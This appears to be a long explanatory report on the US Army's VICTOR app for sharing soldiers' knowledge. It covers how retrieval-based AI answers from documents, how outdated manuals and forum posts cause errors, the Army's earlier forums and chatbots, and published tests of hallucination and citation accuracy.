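NDTV and Semafor both wrote that the system was "trained on" information from recent wars. Training, unlike retrieval, adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine which words it produces. What the model learns from a report is spread across those numbers, and the model doesn't store the report as a separate item that someone could open, date or delete.

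When a new drone manual comes out, the Army only needs to add it to a RAG system's index and mark the old one as replaced. Lewis and colleagues showed that they could update their system's knowledge by swapping the index, without retraining the model. A model trained on the old manual would need more training and might still sometimes repeat the old rule. Training also makes permissions harder to enforce. If the Army trained a model on restricted reports, parts of them could appear in answers to anyone who had the app, and no document filter would prevent it.

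The prototype's citations suggest that it uses retrieval, since a model on its own has no reliable record of where its sentences come from. But a system can combine retrieval with fine-tuning. Lewis's team trained the part that encodes questions and the part that writes answers, but left the document index fixed. The fine-tuning Miller mentioned might likewise teach a model Army abbreviations, or how long an answer should be, while the facts stay in the index.

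### When the sources disagree

Suppose the sergeant then asks when to bring the drone back in extreme cold. The search returns three passages, all invented for this example. The current manual sets the turn-back point at 40 percent battery charge, and the edition it replaced set it at 25 percent. Two weeks ago, a platoon in Alaska posted on the forum that a newly issued battery had died at 50 percent. The passages use nearly the same words, so their similarity scores are nearly the same. Cosine similarity measures whether a passage is on the subject, not whether it is authoritative or still in force.

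*ConflictRAG* (2026) points out that a conventional system passes all three to the model together and may produce an inconsistent answer without flagging the conflict. The right way to handle a conflict depends on its cause. Cattan and colleagues distinguish cases where a source is out of date, a source is false, the sources really disagree, or the sources only seem to disagree because they are about different things. They collected 458 questions, most of them likely to bring up conflicting web pages, and found that language models often answered in the wrong way for the type of conflict. The models did substantially better when the researchers told them to reason about the conflict first.

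Choosing between the two manuals is easy for a person, who would use the newer one, but it can be surprisingly hard for software. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. On medical questions that the models had answered correctly on their own, adding one outdated document made a Llama model answer wrongly 30 percent of the time and a Qwen model 37 percent. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. In a further test, showing GPT-5.5, a stronger model, one outdated document per question overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

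This is a problem for VICTOR's designers, because telling a model to stick to the documents is also a standard way to stop it from making things up. The test was harder than the sergeant's case in one respect, because each model was given only the outdated document, while the sergeant's would get both editions. The danger is greatest when the search finds only the old one. The test was easier in another respect, because it counted only questions the models could already answer. For an unpublished Army method, the model's training may have included nothing that contradicts the old page.

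Printing a date on each passage is not enough. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of their cases and kept the old document the same but changed the date on which the model had to answer, and the models changed their answers only a little. When the researchers stated outright when the guidance stopped applying, the two large models switched to the current answer in at least 47 of the 50 cases.

The Army can apply this result to doctrine because it knows when one manual replaces another and can record that in the label. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a system that keeps track of editions. On 100 questions about 34 technical documents, the system answered 90 percent correctly, against 58 percent for an ordinary RAG system. The same team built the system and wrote the questions, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere, but the approach suits field manuals well. It also lets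 the Army keep old editions, which a unit with older equipment may still need.

The forum post is harder to judge, because nobody issues a notice when a unit's observation stops being true. The platoon might have had one faulty battery. It might also have found a real defect in a battery that did not exist when the Army wrote the manual, in which case the sergeant most needs the newest and least official source. VICTOR would present the post as the rule if it always preferred the latest source, and would leave out the warning if it always preferred doctrine. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues against such fixed rules, citing an answer that faithfully repeated a joke from a forum thread although the model's own knowledge contradicted it. But a model's own knowledge is no safer in general, because it is good on well-known subjects and poor on obscure ones, such as how one platoon's batteries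 behave.

Cattan's team found only five cases of misinformation among their 458 questions. They thought the number was low partly because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. An Army forum would not have that protection unless the Army built it.

A good reply would give 40 percent as the current rule, with the paragraph and date of the manual. It would add that one platoon has reported a newer battery failing at 50 percent, and that nobody has validated the report. It would leave out the old edition. The sergeant could then turn back at 55 percent and lose only a few minutes of flying. In other disagreements, no cautious choice satisfies both sources. If they differed on whether to send the drone ahead of a patrol or keep it back, she would need to know more about who recommended what. The Combined Arms Command has promised soldiers "only the most relevant resources", but neither its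 announcement nor Reese's reported remarks explain how VICTOR weighs a manual against a post.

### How small errors add up

Even a good system makes mistakes at each step, and these mistakes accumulate. Suppose, to use invented rates, that the search finds the passage the sergeant needs 90 percent of the time, and the model then uses it correctly 95 percent of the time. If all other cases end in a wrong answer, the system is right 85.5 percent of the time (0.90 × 0.95).

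Her first question was broader, though. To use a drone in Alaska, she needs to know how to fly it in the cold, how to get permission to use the airspace, and how to hide the launch site. If these points are in three passages, and the search finds each one 90 percent of the time independently of the others, it finds all three in 0.90³ = 72.9 percent of cases. Multiplying by 0.95 leaves about 69 percent.

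The true figure would move back toward 85.5 percent if all three passages were in the same chapter, because the search would tend to find all of them or none. It would drop to about 62 percent if the model could misread each passage separately. The model might also know the answer without any passage, which would help with published doctrine but hardly at all with unit reports.

With these numbers, improving the search first makes sense. Raising the chance of finding each passage from 90 to 97 percent would lift the three-passage result from 69 to about 87 percent, while a model that never misused a passage would lift it only to 73 percent. The sergeant also may not notice when the search fails. If it misses the passage on airspace, she still gets an answer that is correct about batteries and launch sites.

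### Where the network is weak or gone

HigherGov's contract entry describes VICTOR as software as a service, so the phone most likely sends each question to remote servers that do the searching and writing. A question and a page of text come to a few kilobytes, which even a slow link can carry. Opening the manual behind a citation could mean downloading many megabytes, however, so a soldier with a weak signal might get the answer but be unable to check it. The app could avoid this by sending the cited paragraph with the reply.

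If an enemy jams the network, or the unit switches off its phones to avoid detection, a system of this kind can't give answers. To work offline, the phone would need its own copy of the passages and their vectors, an embedding model and a language model. A modern phone has enough storage for these. The vectors for 100,000 passages, with 768 four-byte numbers in each, would need about 300 megabytes, and a language model with 4 billion parameters can be compressed to about 2 gigabytes. But running the model would drain the battery, which is a particular problem in cold places such as Alaska in winter.

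Quality is a bigger problem. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters improved only modestly when given the expiry dates of old guidance, while models about ten times as large became nearly perfect. A phone working offline would have to use a small model, and its copies of the documents would age until it reconnected. It would also hold restricted material, and a soldier could lose the phone or an enemy could capture it. A more modest fallback would be to save a few manuals on the phone with an ordinary word search.

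The Army's August announcement calls VICTOR "mobile-first" but does not mention offline use. AFCEA reported that Reese spoke of a "mesh network" that would let soldiers share rapidly across the force. In communications, the term means devices that relay data for one another without a central tower, which would be useful offline. But Reese was talking about breaking down barriers between parts of the Army, so he may have used the term loosely.

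Army officials have spoken more openly about the problem in connection with another program, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which gives commanders and their units shared data and software. In Heininger's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (2025), Col. Chris Anderson said that AI at headquarters has almost unlimited storage and computing power, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story." By July 2026 the Army was ready to expand NGC2 across the force. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), NGC2 will provide resilient communications over long distances and let everyone from the individual soldier to the corps run AI applications. VICTOR might eventually run over that network, but the Army has not announced plans to do this.

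## What earlier Army forums and chatbots showed in use

The Army has spent more than 20 years trying to get soldiers to share what they know online, and since 2024 it has also given them chatbots. Several of these systems were meant to do part of what the Army wants from VICTOR. Public records show how many people signed up, what some of them complained about, and which systems the Army later closed. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between units that used one of these tools and similar units that did not, so the records don't show whether the tools improved units' performance.

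| System | Purpose | Years | Reported use | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompanyCommand and the Army forums modeled on it | Advice between soldiers in the same job | Website from 2000, Army program from 2004 | More than 295,000 members | Forums moved to milBook, which closed in April 2025 |
| Wiki manuals | Letting soldiers edit field manuals | Trial began July 2009 | 15,000 visits, about 80 changes | The wiki platform closed in April 2025 |
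| Joint Lessons Learned Information System | Official database of observations | Official system since 2008 | No public figure | Still in use |
| Quick-Fire | Searching observations and doctrine | On Army Vantage by mid-2025 | No public figure | Current status unclear |
| CamoGPT | General chatbot for the Army | Since spring 2024 | 75,000 users in August 2025 | The Army now prefers GenAI.mil |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial chatbots for the whole Pentagon | Since December 2025 | At least 1.7 million users | Growing |
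| AI-Assisted Maintenance | Answers from repair manuals | Pilot in 2026 | About 4,000 users gave feedback | Still a pilot |

### The forum that company commanders built

In the late 1990s two Army captains, Nate Allen and Tony Burgess, swapped stories on their back porches in Hawaii about commanding a company, a unit of about 150 soldiers. To open that conversation to every company commander, they and a few others launched CompanyCommand.com in 2000, according to Anecdote's *Company Command*. Nancy Dixon (2013), who studies how organizations learn, dates the beginnings to 1995, so the conversations probably started well before the website.

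Officers who had commanded companies ran the forum. Capt. Chanda Mofu, for example, commanded two infantry companies in Iraq and helped lead CompanyCommand after coming home. Dixon found that experienced officers still ran the forum after the Army moved it behind its firewall. She was sympathetic to the forum, however. Her Social Media Today author profile, *Nancy Dixon*, lists a book about CompanyCommand that she wrote with its founders.

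The Army set up its own forum program in response to the success of CompanyCommand and a similar site, NCONet (Huffman and Nelson, *Leveraging Communities of Practice to Enhance Professional Development*, 2011). The program began in 2004 with four forums and about 20,000 members. Membership later passed 295,000, according to the U.S. Army's *Army organization chooses milBook to reach broader audience*. In *Soldiers’ Online Chats Produce Valuable Army Knowledge, Colonel Says* (2008), Col. James Galvin, who ran the office in charge, described the attraction: soldiers with similar jobs could talk candidly behind a password, and each forum had a facilitator.

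Membership figures are a poor measure of how many people contributed. *Army Professional Forums reach 250,000 members* (Ackerly, 2012) reports that the 250,000th member, Staff Sgt. Matthew Taylor, taught soldiers how to deal with homemade bombs and joined so that his unit would keep up with the latest trends and methods. He could do that by reading other members' posts without writing any himself.

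One of the largest forums, S-1 Net, had 104,000 members, equal to about a third of the total. That share is rough because some soldiers probably belonged to several forums. S-1 Net offered personnel staff the latest guidance and answers to questions about human resources. A good part of the demand was evidently for help with paperwork, which fits Lauren Kahn's view that the near-term value of a tool like VICTOR lies in administrative work.

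### Three moves and a deletion

The Army supported these forums but repeatedly changed their software. Some former members of CompanyCommand and NCONet later complained that the identity-card login kept people out, that the new platform was hard to use, and that much of the old content was never transferred. People who complain online aren't a representative sample, and total membership kept rising after the Army took over. But the complaints could still be accurate if many people registered and few came back.

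The forums next moved to milBook, part of milSuite, a set of collaboration tools for the Defense Department. When Stankovich (2014), a first sergeant, asked other soldiers online whether they used milSuite, one said it was a great tool if people took part, but that they didn't. Another found it cumbersome and used it only because S-1 Net had moved there. These are only two soldiers, but their answers show how a forum can decline even when nothing is wrong with its content, because readers who expect few replies stop asking questions.

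In *Goodbye CompanyCommand.com?* (2009), Small Wars Journal passed on an email warning that budget cuts might close the site, though the journal did not know how serious the proposal was.

The Army shut down Army Knowledge Online, the intranet that had hosted many of the forums, and the milSuite team recommended its own product as an alternative, according to the U.S. Army's *Enterprise Services Wraps Up Army Knowledge Online Legacy*. The Army then closed milSuite on April 30, 2025. The U.S. Army's *Army to sunset milSuite platform* (2025) warned that all data would be permanently deleted and none transferred automatically, so users had to export whatever they wanted to keep. The announcement came 19 days before the deadline, although an earlier notice had told users to leave by the end of March.

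milSuite held a good deal of practical knowledge. In 2013 its wiki had information on more than 700 communications and intelligence systems, including whom to contact about each one, according to the U.S. Army's *milSuite 4.0* (2013). Some organizations probably saved their pages, but there is no public count of what survived. Any discussion that nobody exported is gone, so VICTOR cannot ingest it. Nine months after the deletion, the Army signed a contract for a new platform where soldiers would share their experience.

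That history gives soldiers a reason to hesitate before writing a long post on VICTOR. The Army could reassure them by promising to keep the posts in a form that any later system can read, but whether it can keep that promise depends on what the contract says about data rights.

VICTOR's chatbot, VictorBot, could also weaken the forum it draws on. On CompanyCommand, a question from one captain prompted answers from others. If VictorBot answers immediately from old threads, fewer new questions may reach people who have just come back from the field. To reduce this risk, the Army could send a question to the forum when VictorBot answers it poorly, and make a named person responsible for finding a reply.

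### Soldiers as editors of doctrine

In the summer of 2009, the Army put seven field manuals on milWiki, which used the same software as Wikipedia, and let soldiers edit them. Two covered subjects that VICTOR's users are likely to ask about, drones and cold-weather operations. A manual normally took three to five years to update, according to Ackerly (2009) in *Army announces test of wikis to revise TTPs*, and the Army hoped to extend wiki editing to more than 200 others.

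Cohen (2009) reported in *Care to Write Army Doctrine?* that anybody with an Army identity card could edit a manual. The change appeared immediately under the contributor's name, and a team assigned to the manual reviewed it afterward. At a planning workshop, somebody raised the risk of publishing changes before review, asking what would happen if a soldier changed the safe distance from a grenade from 15 feet to 5.

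The bigger problem was that few soldiers changed anything. Cohen found little editing after six weeks. Later that year Dixon reported in Social Media Today that the site had received 15,000 visits, about 80 changes to content and some 40 discussions since the start of July. By then there were 16 manuals on the wiki, so each had received about five changes on average, though some had been online for less time than others. Dixon thought this might be normal, since about 1 percent of an online community usually writes most of the material. But her figures are for visits rather than people, so they are hard to compare with that rule of thumb.

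Not every change was a correction. To illustrate why soldiers should pass on information, one sergeant added a story from Iraq in 2004 about a Spanish-speaking family who hoped to reach the United States through Mexico. The story may have made the manual more interesting, but it didn't change the advice.

People close to the trial gave several explanations for the low numbers. Clinton Ancker, who then directed the doctrine office, had wondered at the launch how many busy soldiers would take the time, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Wiki site helps Army update field manuals*. Christopher Paparone, a professor at an Army college, told Cohen that many soldiers in the field saw little use in doctrine except as a starting point for improvising. Jim Benn, Ancker's deputy, gave Dixon the explanation that may be most useful for VICTOR, which was that soldiers knew the manuals did not match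 what they were doing in Iraq and Afghanistan but thought it was the Training and Doctrine Command's job to fix them.

Better software would not change the belief that somebody else writes the manuals. A phone might make contributing easier, since in 2009 a soldier first had to log in to the Army intranet and click through several menus. But a squad leader who holds that belief still has little reason to contribute. Ancker expected military discipline to help, because soldiers tend to do what the boss tells them, but nothing in the published figures suggests that it did. Members of CompanyCommand had the easier task of answering a colleague who had a problem.

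The contributions also needed a lot of editing. In *Doctrine Development*, Howard (2011) quotes an Army doctrine editor on a draft that many people had written on the wiki. The editor found some very good ideas in it, but also text that was "disjointed, redundant, inconsistent, and inaccurate", including passages based on doctrine that had since changed. Howard replied that the Army's schools produce drafts just like it, which is why the Army has editors. Outdated text also causes problems for language models, as the tests by Ahmed and colleagues showed, so in VICTOR the problem would come from both the human sources and the software.

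The idea survived for a while after the trial. The White House's *Wikified Army Field Guide* praised it without reporting any results, and the U.S. Army's *Doctrine 2015*, a later reform of the manuals, listed wikis among its tools. The Army Operational Knowledge Management office used milWiki to revise a manual on its own specialty, whose readers had a professional interest in contributing. MilWiki closed with the rest of milSuite in 2025.

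### The database that survived

The Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS) has outlasted the forums and the wiki. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program* (2008) made it the Defense Department's official system for lessons, and 18 years later the Joint Chiefs still link to it on a page about the program. Users need a military identity card to log in.

JLLIS probably survived because official instructions require it, whereas the forums depended on people who liked them, so its survival is weak evidence that people use it. No public figures show how many people search JLLIS or what they do with the results. Erwin's *Massive volumes of 'lessons learned' not put to use* describes a two-year GAO investigation that found defense planners did not consistently use lessons when they wrote or revised plans, partly because the Joint Staff's guidance did not specifically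 require them to.

Making the database easier to search would help planners who try to find lessons and give up, but not those who never open it. VICTOR might reach planners who never open the database if it appeared inside the software where staffs already write their plans, but the Army has described it as a separate mobile application.

### Quick-Fire was already much like VICTOR

The Center for Army Lessons Learned addressed the search problem with Quick-Fire, its dashboard of observations. Quick-Fire first ran on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The center then moved the data to Army Vantage, the Army's main data platform, where it could add AI tools. *Transforming Lessons Learned* (Hillner, 2024) describes the resulting system. The page is dated January 2024 but lists the system's capabilities as of the third quarter of fiscal year 2025 (April to June 2025), so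 somebody must have updated it.

By then, a user could ask Quick-Fire a question in plain language and get an answer drawn from observations, doctrine and other documents, with links to the sources. Quick-Fire could also search videos, and the center had put its entire archive of publications into the system. These features cover most of what officials have promised from VICTOR, apart from the forum and the personal profile.

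Quick-Fire's mobile version was offline in 2025, but the center intended to have a new one under development by early 2026, along with reports and videos from the combat training centers. In the summer of 2026, it planned to make Quick-Fire the "lessons learned engine" of HAVOC, a larger system meant to break down the Army's information silos. The Army awarded the VICTOR contract in January 2026, the same quarter as the planned mobile work, and announced the first testers in August, when Quick-Fire was due to join HAVOC.

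VICTOR may have replaced Quick-Fire, or it may use Quick-Fire's data with a new interface. The Army has not explained the relationship in its public statements about VICTOR. Reusing the data would have saved a good deal of cleaning and indexing, work that Torch Research may otherwise be repeating a year after the center finished it. Hillner gives no figures for Quick-Fire's users, accuracy or time saved, so there is no public evidence that it had failed and needed replacing.

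Quick-Fire could generate after action reports automatically. A good draft might help a tired staff write a report it would otherwise have skipped. But if VICTOR later ingests AI-written reports, an error in one could look like independent support for the same error elsewhere. The Army could limit this risk by labeling such reports and keeping the notes or recordings used to write them.

### From CamoGPT to GenAI.mil

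CamoGPT was the Army's first widely used chatbot. A team at the Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center began work on it in fall 2023 and released it in spring 2024. By August 2025 it had 75,000 users, according to Comanse (2025) in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, although it was still a prototype with no internet access. Soldiers could use it on both unclassified and secret networks.

Three service members and five contractors built CamoGPT. They hosted free models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral instead of training their own. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the team, thought a model made for the Army would handle Army acronyms much better and give advice based on doctrine. This is plausible, but Comanse reports no test of it and no error rate for CamoGPT.

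In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. It began with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT Mil and Grok followed on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An official quoted by Oliverio recommended Gemini for search and ChatGPT for work with text. The Army and the other services have adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred AI system.

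GenAI.mil's user numbers are large but confusing. In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). About half a million seemed to use AI almost every day. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than Mazol had given for the platform's whole life. Mazol may have been using an old figure, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same total at the beginning of July.

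Constantin (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* of 1.5 million "daily" users in June, three times Mazol's later estimate of the heavy users. The 1.5 million was more likely the number of people who had ever logged in. None of the figures shows how many of these people are soldiers or how often they got a correct answer.

Even by the lowest count, GenAI.mil attracted far more people in ten months than CamoGPT did in its first year and a half, though the comparison is not quite fair because GenAI.mil serves the whole department. Mazol dismissed the earlier tools as "homebrew, bespoke models" and wants to put the commercial models on secret and top-secret networks too. The Army is introducing VICTOR, a specialized product, while the department's leaders prefer general ones.

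### What doctrine writers use

Writers at the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate began with CamoGPT because it was the only chatbot they could use with controlled unclassified information. They have since moved to the commercial models on GenAI.mil, according to Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*. So CamoGPT lost its advantage once the commercial models were also permitted to handle that information.

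The writers still use specialized tools. They use Vantage for data from Army exercises, and they built a tool that searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a job that could once take days. Stenson reported that in February the directorate was also working with the Combined Arms Command and industry on an AI tool for doctrine writers. Richard Creed said the basic measure of whether such tools are useful is access to data.

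The gains so far are modest. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan once asked a chatbot to develop an idea and got three paragraphs, from which the writers kept one sentence that he thought was powerful. The most common mistake he and his colleagues see is an invented source, such as a 1994 *Military Review* article by a Colonel Jones. A system that retrieves real documents should make this less common because it can check that a cited document is in its index.

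Some material may never reach any of these tools. DefenseScoop's *Army says it’s using AI to help produce doctrine* could not establish which data the writers' tools drew on. It also reported that the military's main authority on bomb-disposal technology had warned technicians not to upload closely guarded technical material to AI models, even on Pentagon platforms. If other offices withhold their own documents for the same reason, VICTOR's collection will have gaps that soldiers cannot see.

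### The maintenance assistant

The most useful comparison for VICTOR may be AI-Assisted Maintenance (AIAM), a web application for fixing radios and vehicles that the Army's Communications-Electronics Command is piloting. It answers questions from technical manuals on a phone, tablet or laptop. Lawrence (2026) interviewed Col. Cory Armstead, one of the officers responsible, for *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*. The work began nearly two years before the October 2026 article, and the command tried an early version with soldiers at the National Training Center, a big exercise site in California.

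In that early version, the team gave a manual to a language model and let soldiers ask questions. Armstead said this produced "a lot of hallucinations". After several attempts, the team had the AI navigate digitized manuals and pull its answers directly from them, which he said reduced the hallucinations. His account suggests that retrieval worked better than the simpler approach, but he gave no error rates for either.

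About 4,000 AIAM users have given feedback, and most asked for more equipment or for changes to the procedures. The requests for more equipment suggest that users found the tool worth having, but don't show that they repaired anything faster or avoided a wrong repair. Soldiers who stopped using it may not have commented. Nicholaus Saacks, an official quoted in Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance* (2026), hopes AIAM will reduce soldiers' administrative work to give them more time for fighting. The Army could test that by timing repairs with and without it.

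AIAM is narrower than VICTOR. After nearly two years, AIAM covered 200 to 250 manuals out of thousands, while VICTOR's team planned to begin its release about two months after starting to load 1,600 databases. Loading old reports takes less care than turning a repair manual into steps a mechanic can follow, so VICTOR's schedule may not be as bad as this comparison suggests.

AIAM also lets soldiers ask a civilian specialist by chat or video when the AI fails, and supervisors review the maintenance problems that soldiers record. VICTOR's forum could offer similar help if enough experienced people read it. Officials have not described anything like the supervisors' review for VICTOR.

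### Does the Army need another one?

A soldier who gets a weak answer about small drones from ChatGPT Mil can upload the public manual and ask again. He may also have access to Quick-Fire. The squad leader in the motor pool would often be better off with AIAM. VICTOR could therefore add to the problem the Army complained about, which was that soldiers already had too many places to look.

Kahn pointed out that the big laboratories have an advantage in models, which is another argument against a separate tool. The doctrine writers moved away from CamoGPT, which suggests that users notice the difference, or at least that they aren't loyal to an Army product.

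The main reason to have VICTOR is its collection, as Nielsen argued. A soldier could upload last month's report from a battalion in Poland to a general chatbot, but only if he knew the report existed and had a copy. One maintained collection would also spare each unit from building its own. Mazol's colleagues said earlier this year that personnel had created 100,000 agents, or small AI assistants, on GenAI.mil. If even a few hundred of those hold uploaded field manuals, some will keep answering from old editions after the manuals change.

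Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department does not have enough computing power and needs models of the right size for each job. Looking up a paragraph on drone batteries may not require the largest model. VICTOR could also put a soldier in touch with the person who wrote a post, as CompanyCommand did, which ChatGPT Mil cannot do on its own.

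These arguments mostly favor a well-kept collection and an active forum, neither of which requires a separate chatbot. The Army could let the models on GenAI.mil search VICTOR's documents, with the same access rules and citations, and keep the mobile app for soldiers who prefer it. Soldiers would benefit from better commercial models without losing the Army's material, and the collection could outlast the app. Officials have promised that VICTOR will connect existing Army systems but have not said publicly whether GenAI.mil is one of them.

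## Tests of AI systems that answer from documents

Alex Miller presented VICTOR's citations as a protection against error, but the U.S. Army Combined Arms Command gave no accuracy figures when it announced the first testers in August.

Citations protect a soldier only if they help the soldier spot a wrong answer, either because the answer cites no source or because the soldier opens the source and sees the mistake. Researchers have recently tested similar systems on law, tax, medicine and general knowledge. None of the tests below combined Army manuals with a document search, but several used official texts that, like the manuals, are long, technical and often revised.

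*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial products that answer from a customer's own documents. The researchers collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions, loaded the whole collection into each product, and asked every question three times. Three language models graded the answers without being told which product had written them.

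| System | Right answers, all questions | Right when it answered | Answered although the documents held no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's product | 94.8% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 tries |
| Google's product (Gemini) | 96.8% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 tries |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 tries |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 34.0% | Not applicable |

All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, but they published their logs, and their product finished last of the three on their own main score.

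GPT-5.4, the model in OpenAI's product, answered 29 percent of the questions correctly without the documents and 95 percent with them. But the sources did not help identify the remaining errors. On questions that the documents could answer, 98 percent of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Gemini's were based on retrieved passages.

### When the search misses the passage

Searching was easy in this test because each question had its own document, but CustomGPT.ai still returned no source and no answer for about 9 percent of the questions whose answers were in the collection. With the same documents, OpenAI's product left only about 3 percent of all questions unanswered, so the results depend a good deal on how the software searches.

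Larger document collections are harder to answer from. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) cites a test called OfficeQA Pro, which has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. Leading models answered fewer than 5 percent correctly from memory and 34.1 percent with direct access to the pages. The questions also required reasoning about figures, so search errors do not explain every failure.

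Cymbler and colleagues' own system for the French tax code did much better, placing the right text among its top five results for 99 percent of questions. However, 84 percent of the questions included the number of the article that held the answer, whereas soldiers asking VICTOR a question would probably not know the paragraph number.

### When the answer goes beyond its source

Lawyers, like soldiers, need AI systems that don't invent rules. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems on 317 questions about the European Union's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. They split each answer into separate claims and checked whether the evidence supported them.

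The best system combined GPT-5 with ordinary keyword search. It made at least one unsupported claim in 20 percent of its answers on data protection and in 8 percent of those on the civil code. The worst did so in nearly half its answers. (Das and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which commercial legal research tools made errors in about one query out of six.)

Most of the flawed answers contained only one bad claim. GPT-5's answers on data protection were long, with about 18 claims each, and on average only 1.5 percent of the claims lacked support. VICTOR could give fewer flawed answers by keeping its answers short, though a short answer may leave out an exception.

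These percentages are rough. Das and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counted only claims that the evidence contradicted. This should have lowered the figures, but the best system's rate on the civil code doubled to 17 percent. On another 142 questions, written by a legal expert, the systems with GPT-5 made unsupported claims in 18 to 34 percent of answers, compared with 4 to 18 percent for those with the older GPT-4. However, GPT-5 usually contradicted the law less often.

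The search method changed the results as much as the model did. Replacing keyword search with vector search raised GPT-5's rate of flawed answers on data protection from 20 to 36 percent, but lowered a small Llama model's rate on the civil code from 46 to 32 percent. So the Army cannot assume that a score for one combination of search method and model holds for another.

Questions that contain a mistake are a particular problem. One asked how the data protection regulation requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The regulation has no such requirement, but many systems explained the imaginary rule. The best system passed all 13 such questions in the main set but made unsupported claims in nearly a third of its answers to the expert's questions. A soldier could easily make a similar mistake, such as asking what battery level the manual sets for jungle flights when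 it sets none.

### When the citation does not fit

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how much a model's citations depend on what the passages mean. They had a model answer a question from five passages, added four words from its answer to a passage it had not cited, and asked again. The passage that supported the answer was still there, so the model had no good reason to change its citation.

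It changed anyway for about 14 or 15 percent of the statements on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9 percent on a third, and 3 percent on a set based on other web text. In one case, a model correctly named the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film but then cited the plot summary of a cartoon.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, but their experiment does not support a claim that strong, because it tampered with the passages and nobody does that in ordinary use. The result does show how easily similar wording can change which passage a model cites, and similar wording is common in Army documents, where one manual often repeats another. The four models were also small, at about 7 billion parameters each. Three of them had extra training that rewarded correct answers, but this did not make their citations more reliable.

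*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a citation can also be correct by luck, if the model writes from memory and attaches a source that happens to agree. Citing this way is harmless unless the model's memory is out of date and the attached passage only looks relevant.

Even an exact quotation may leave out context that a reader needs to check an answer. Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026), in *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care*, built a set of 1,860 questions on treating battlefield injuries. For the questions about guidance, software copied the reference answers word for word from official sources, and about half of those answers came from a single Army manual. Two physicians and two medical students reviewed a sample, and the most common complaint in their notes was that the quotation omitted context. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025),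 in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write that a citation to one sentence can force people to read the surrounding text before they can check the answer. This is another reason for VICTOR to link to the paragraph in the manual as well as quote it.

### When old and new texts mix

Huwiler and colleagues show how search software mixes up successive editions, using a question about a feature in one release of a programming tool. An ordinary system retrieved passages from three releases, and only those from the newest described the feature as being phased out. An answer that combined all three would have been wrong for at least one release, even though every part had a genuine source.

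Cymbler and colleagues measured how much a well-kept document collection improves AI answers. They wrote 209 questions about French tax rules on particular past dates and gave them to eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On average, the models answered 3.0 percent correctly from memory and 2.7 percent with the current tax code. With a collection that held every version of the code and its dates, they answered 98.3 percent correctly.

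The test's design explains part of the contrast, because the researchers chose questions that the models could not answer from memory and whose answers were no longer in the current text. They also designed the system they were testing. The gap is still striking. The lowest score with the dated collection was 95.2 percent, from a fairly small model, Gemma 3 27B, while GPT-5.5 scored 8.1 percent with only the current code.

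Most soldiers will want the current rule, so their usual risk is getting an old edition that the Army never removed or marked as outdated. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, models given up-to-date documents followed them in 97 to 100 percent of trials. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors caused by old ones by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated text to the top. Loading old files into a new system can easily produce wrong dates, for instance if the software records the upload date as the document's date.

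A model can still make mistakes when shown both editions. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested nine models with 3,050 questions on 644 Bangladeshi customs documents. The models were much better at finding the right version than at rejecting the wrong ones, and they often gave a confident answer from memory instead of relying on the official text.

### When the documents hold no answer

Do Rosario and colleagues discovered by accident that 18 of their 1,000 documents did not contain the fact for which they had been chosen. They kept the 18 questions to test whether the products would respond that they had no answer. With so few questions, the small difference between OpenAI's product and CustomGPT.ai could easily be due to chance, but Gemini answered in all but one of its 54 tries, and its difference from the other two is far too large to be due to chance.

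Of Gemini's 53 answers, 33 were correct because the facts were in its training data. An unpublished report from a unit in Poland would not be in a model's training data, so a model that answered questions about it in a similar way would probably give many more false answers.

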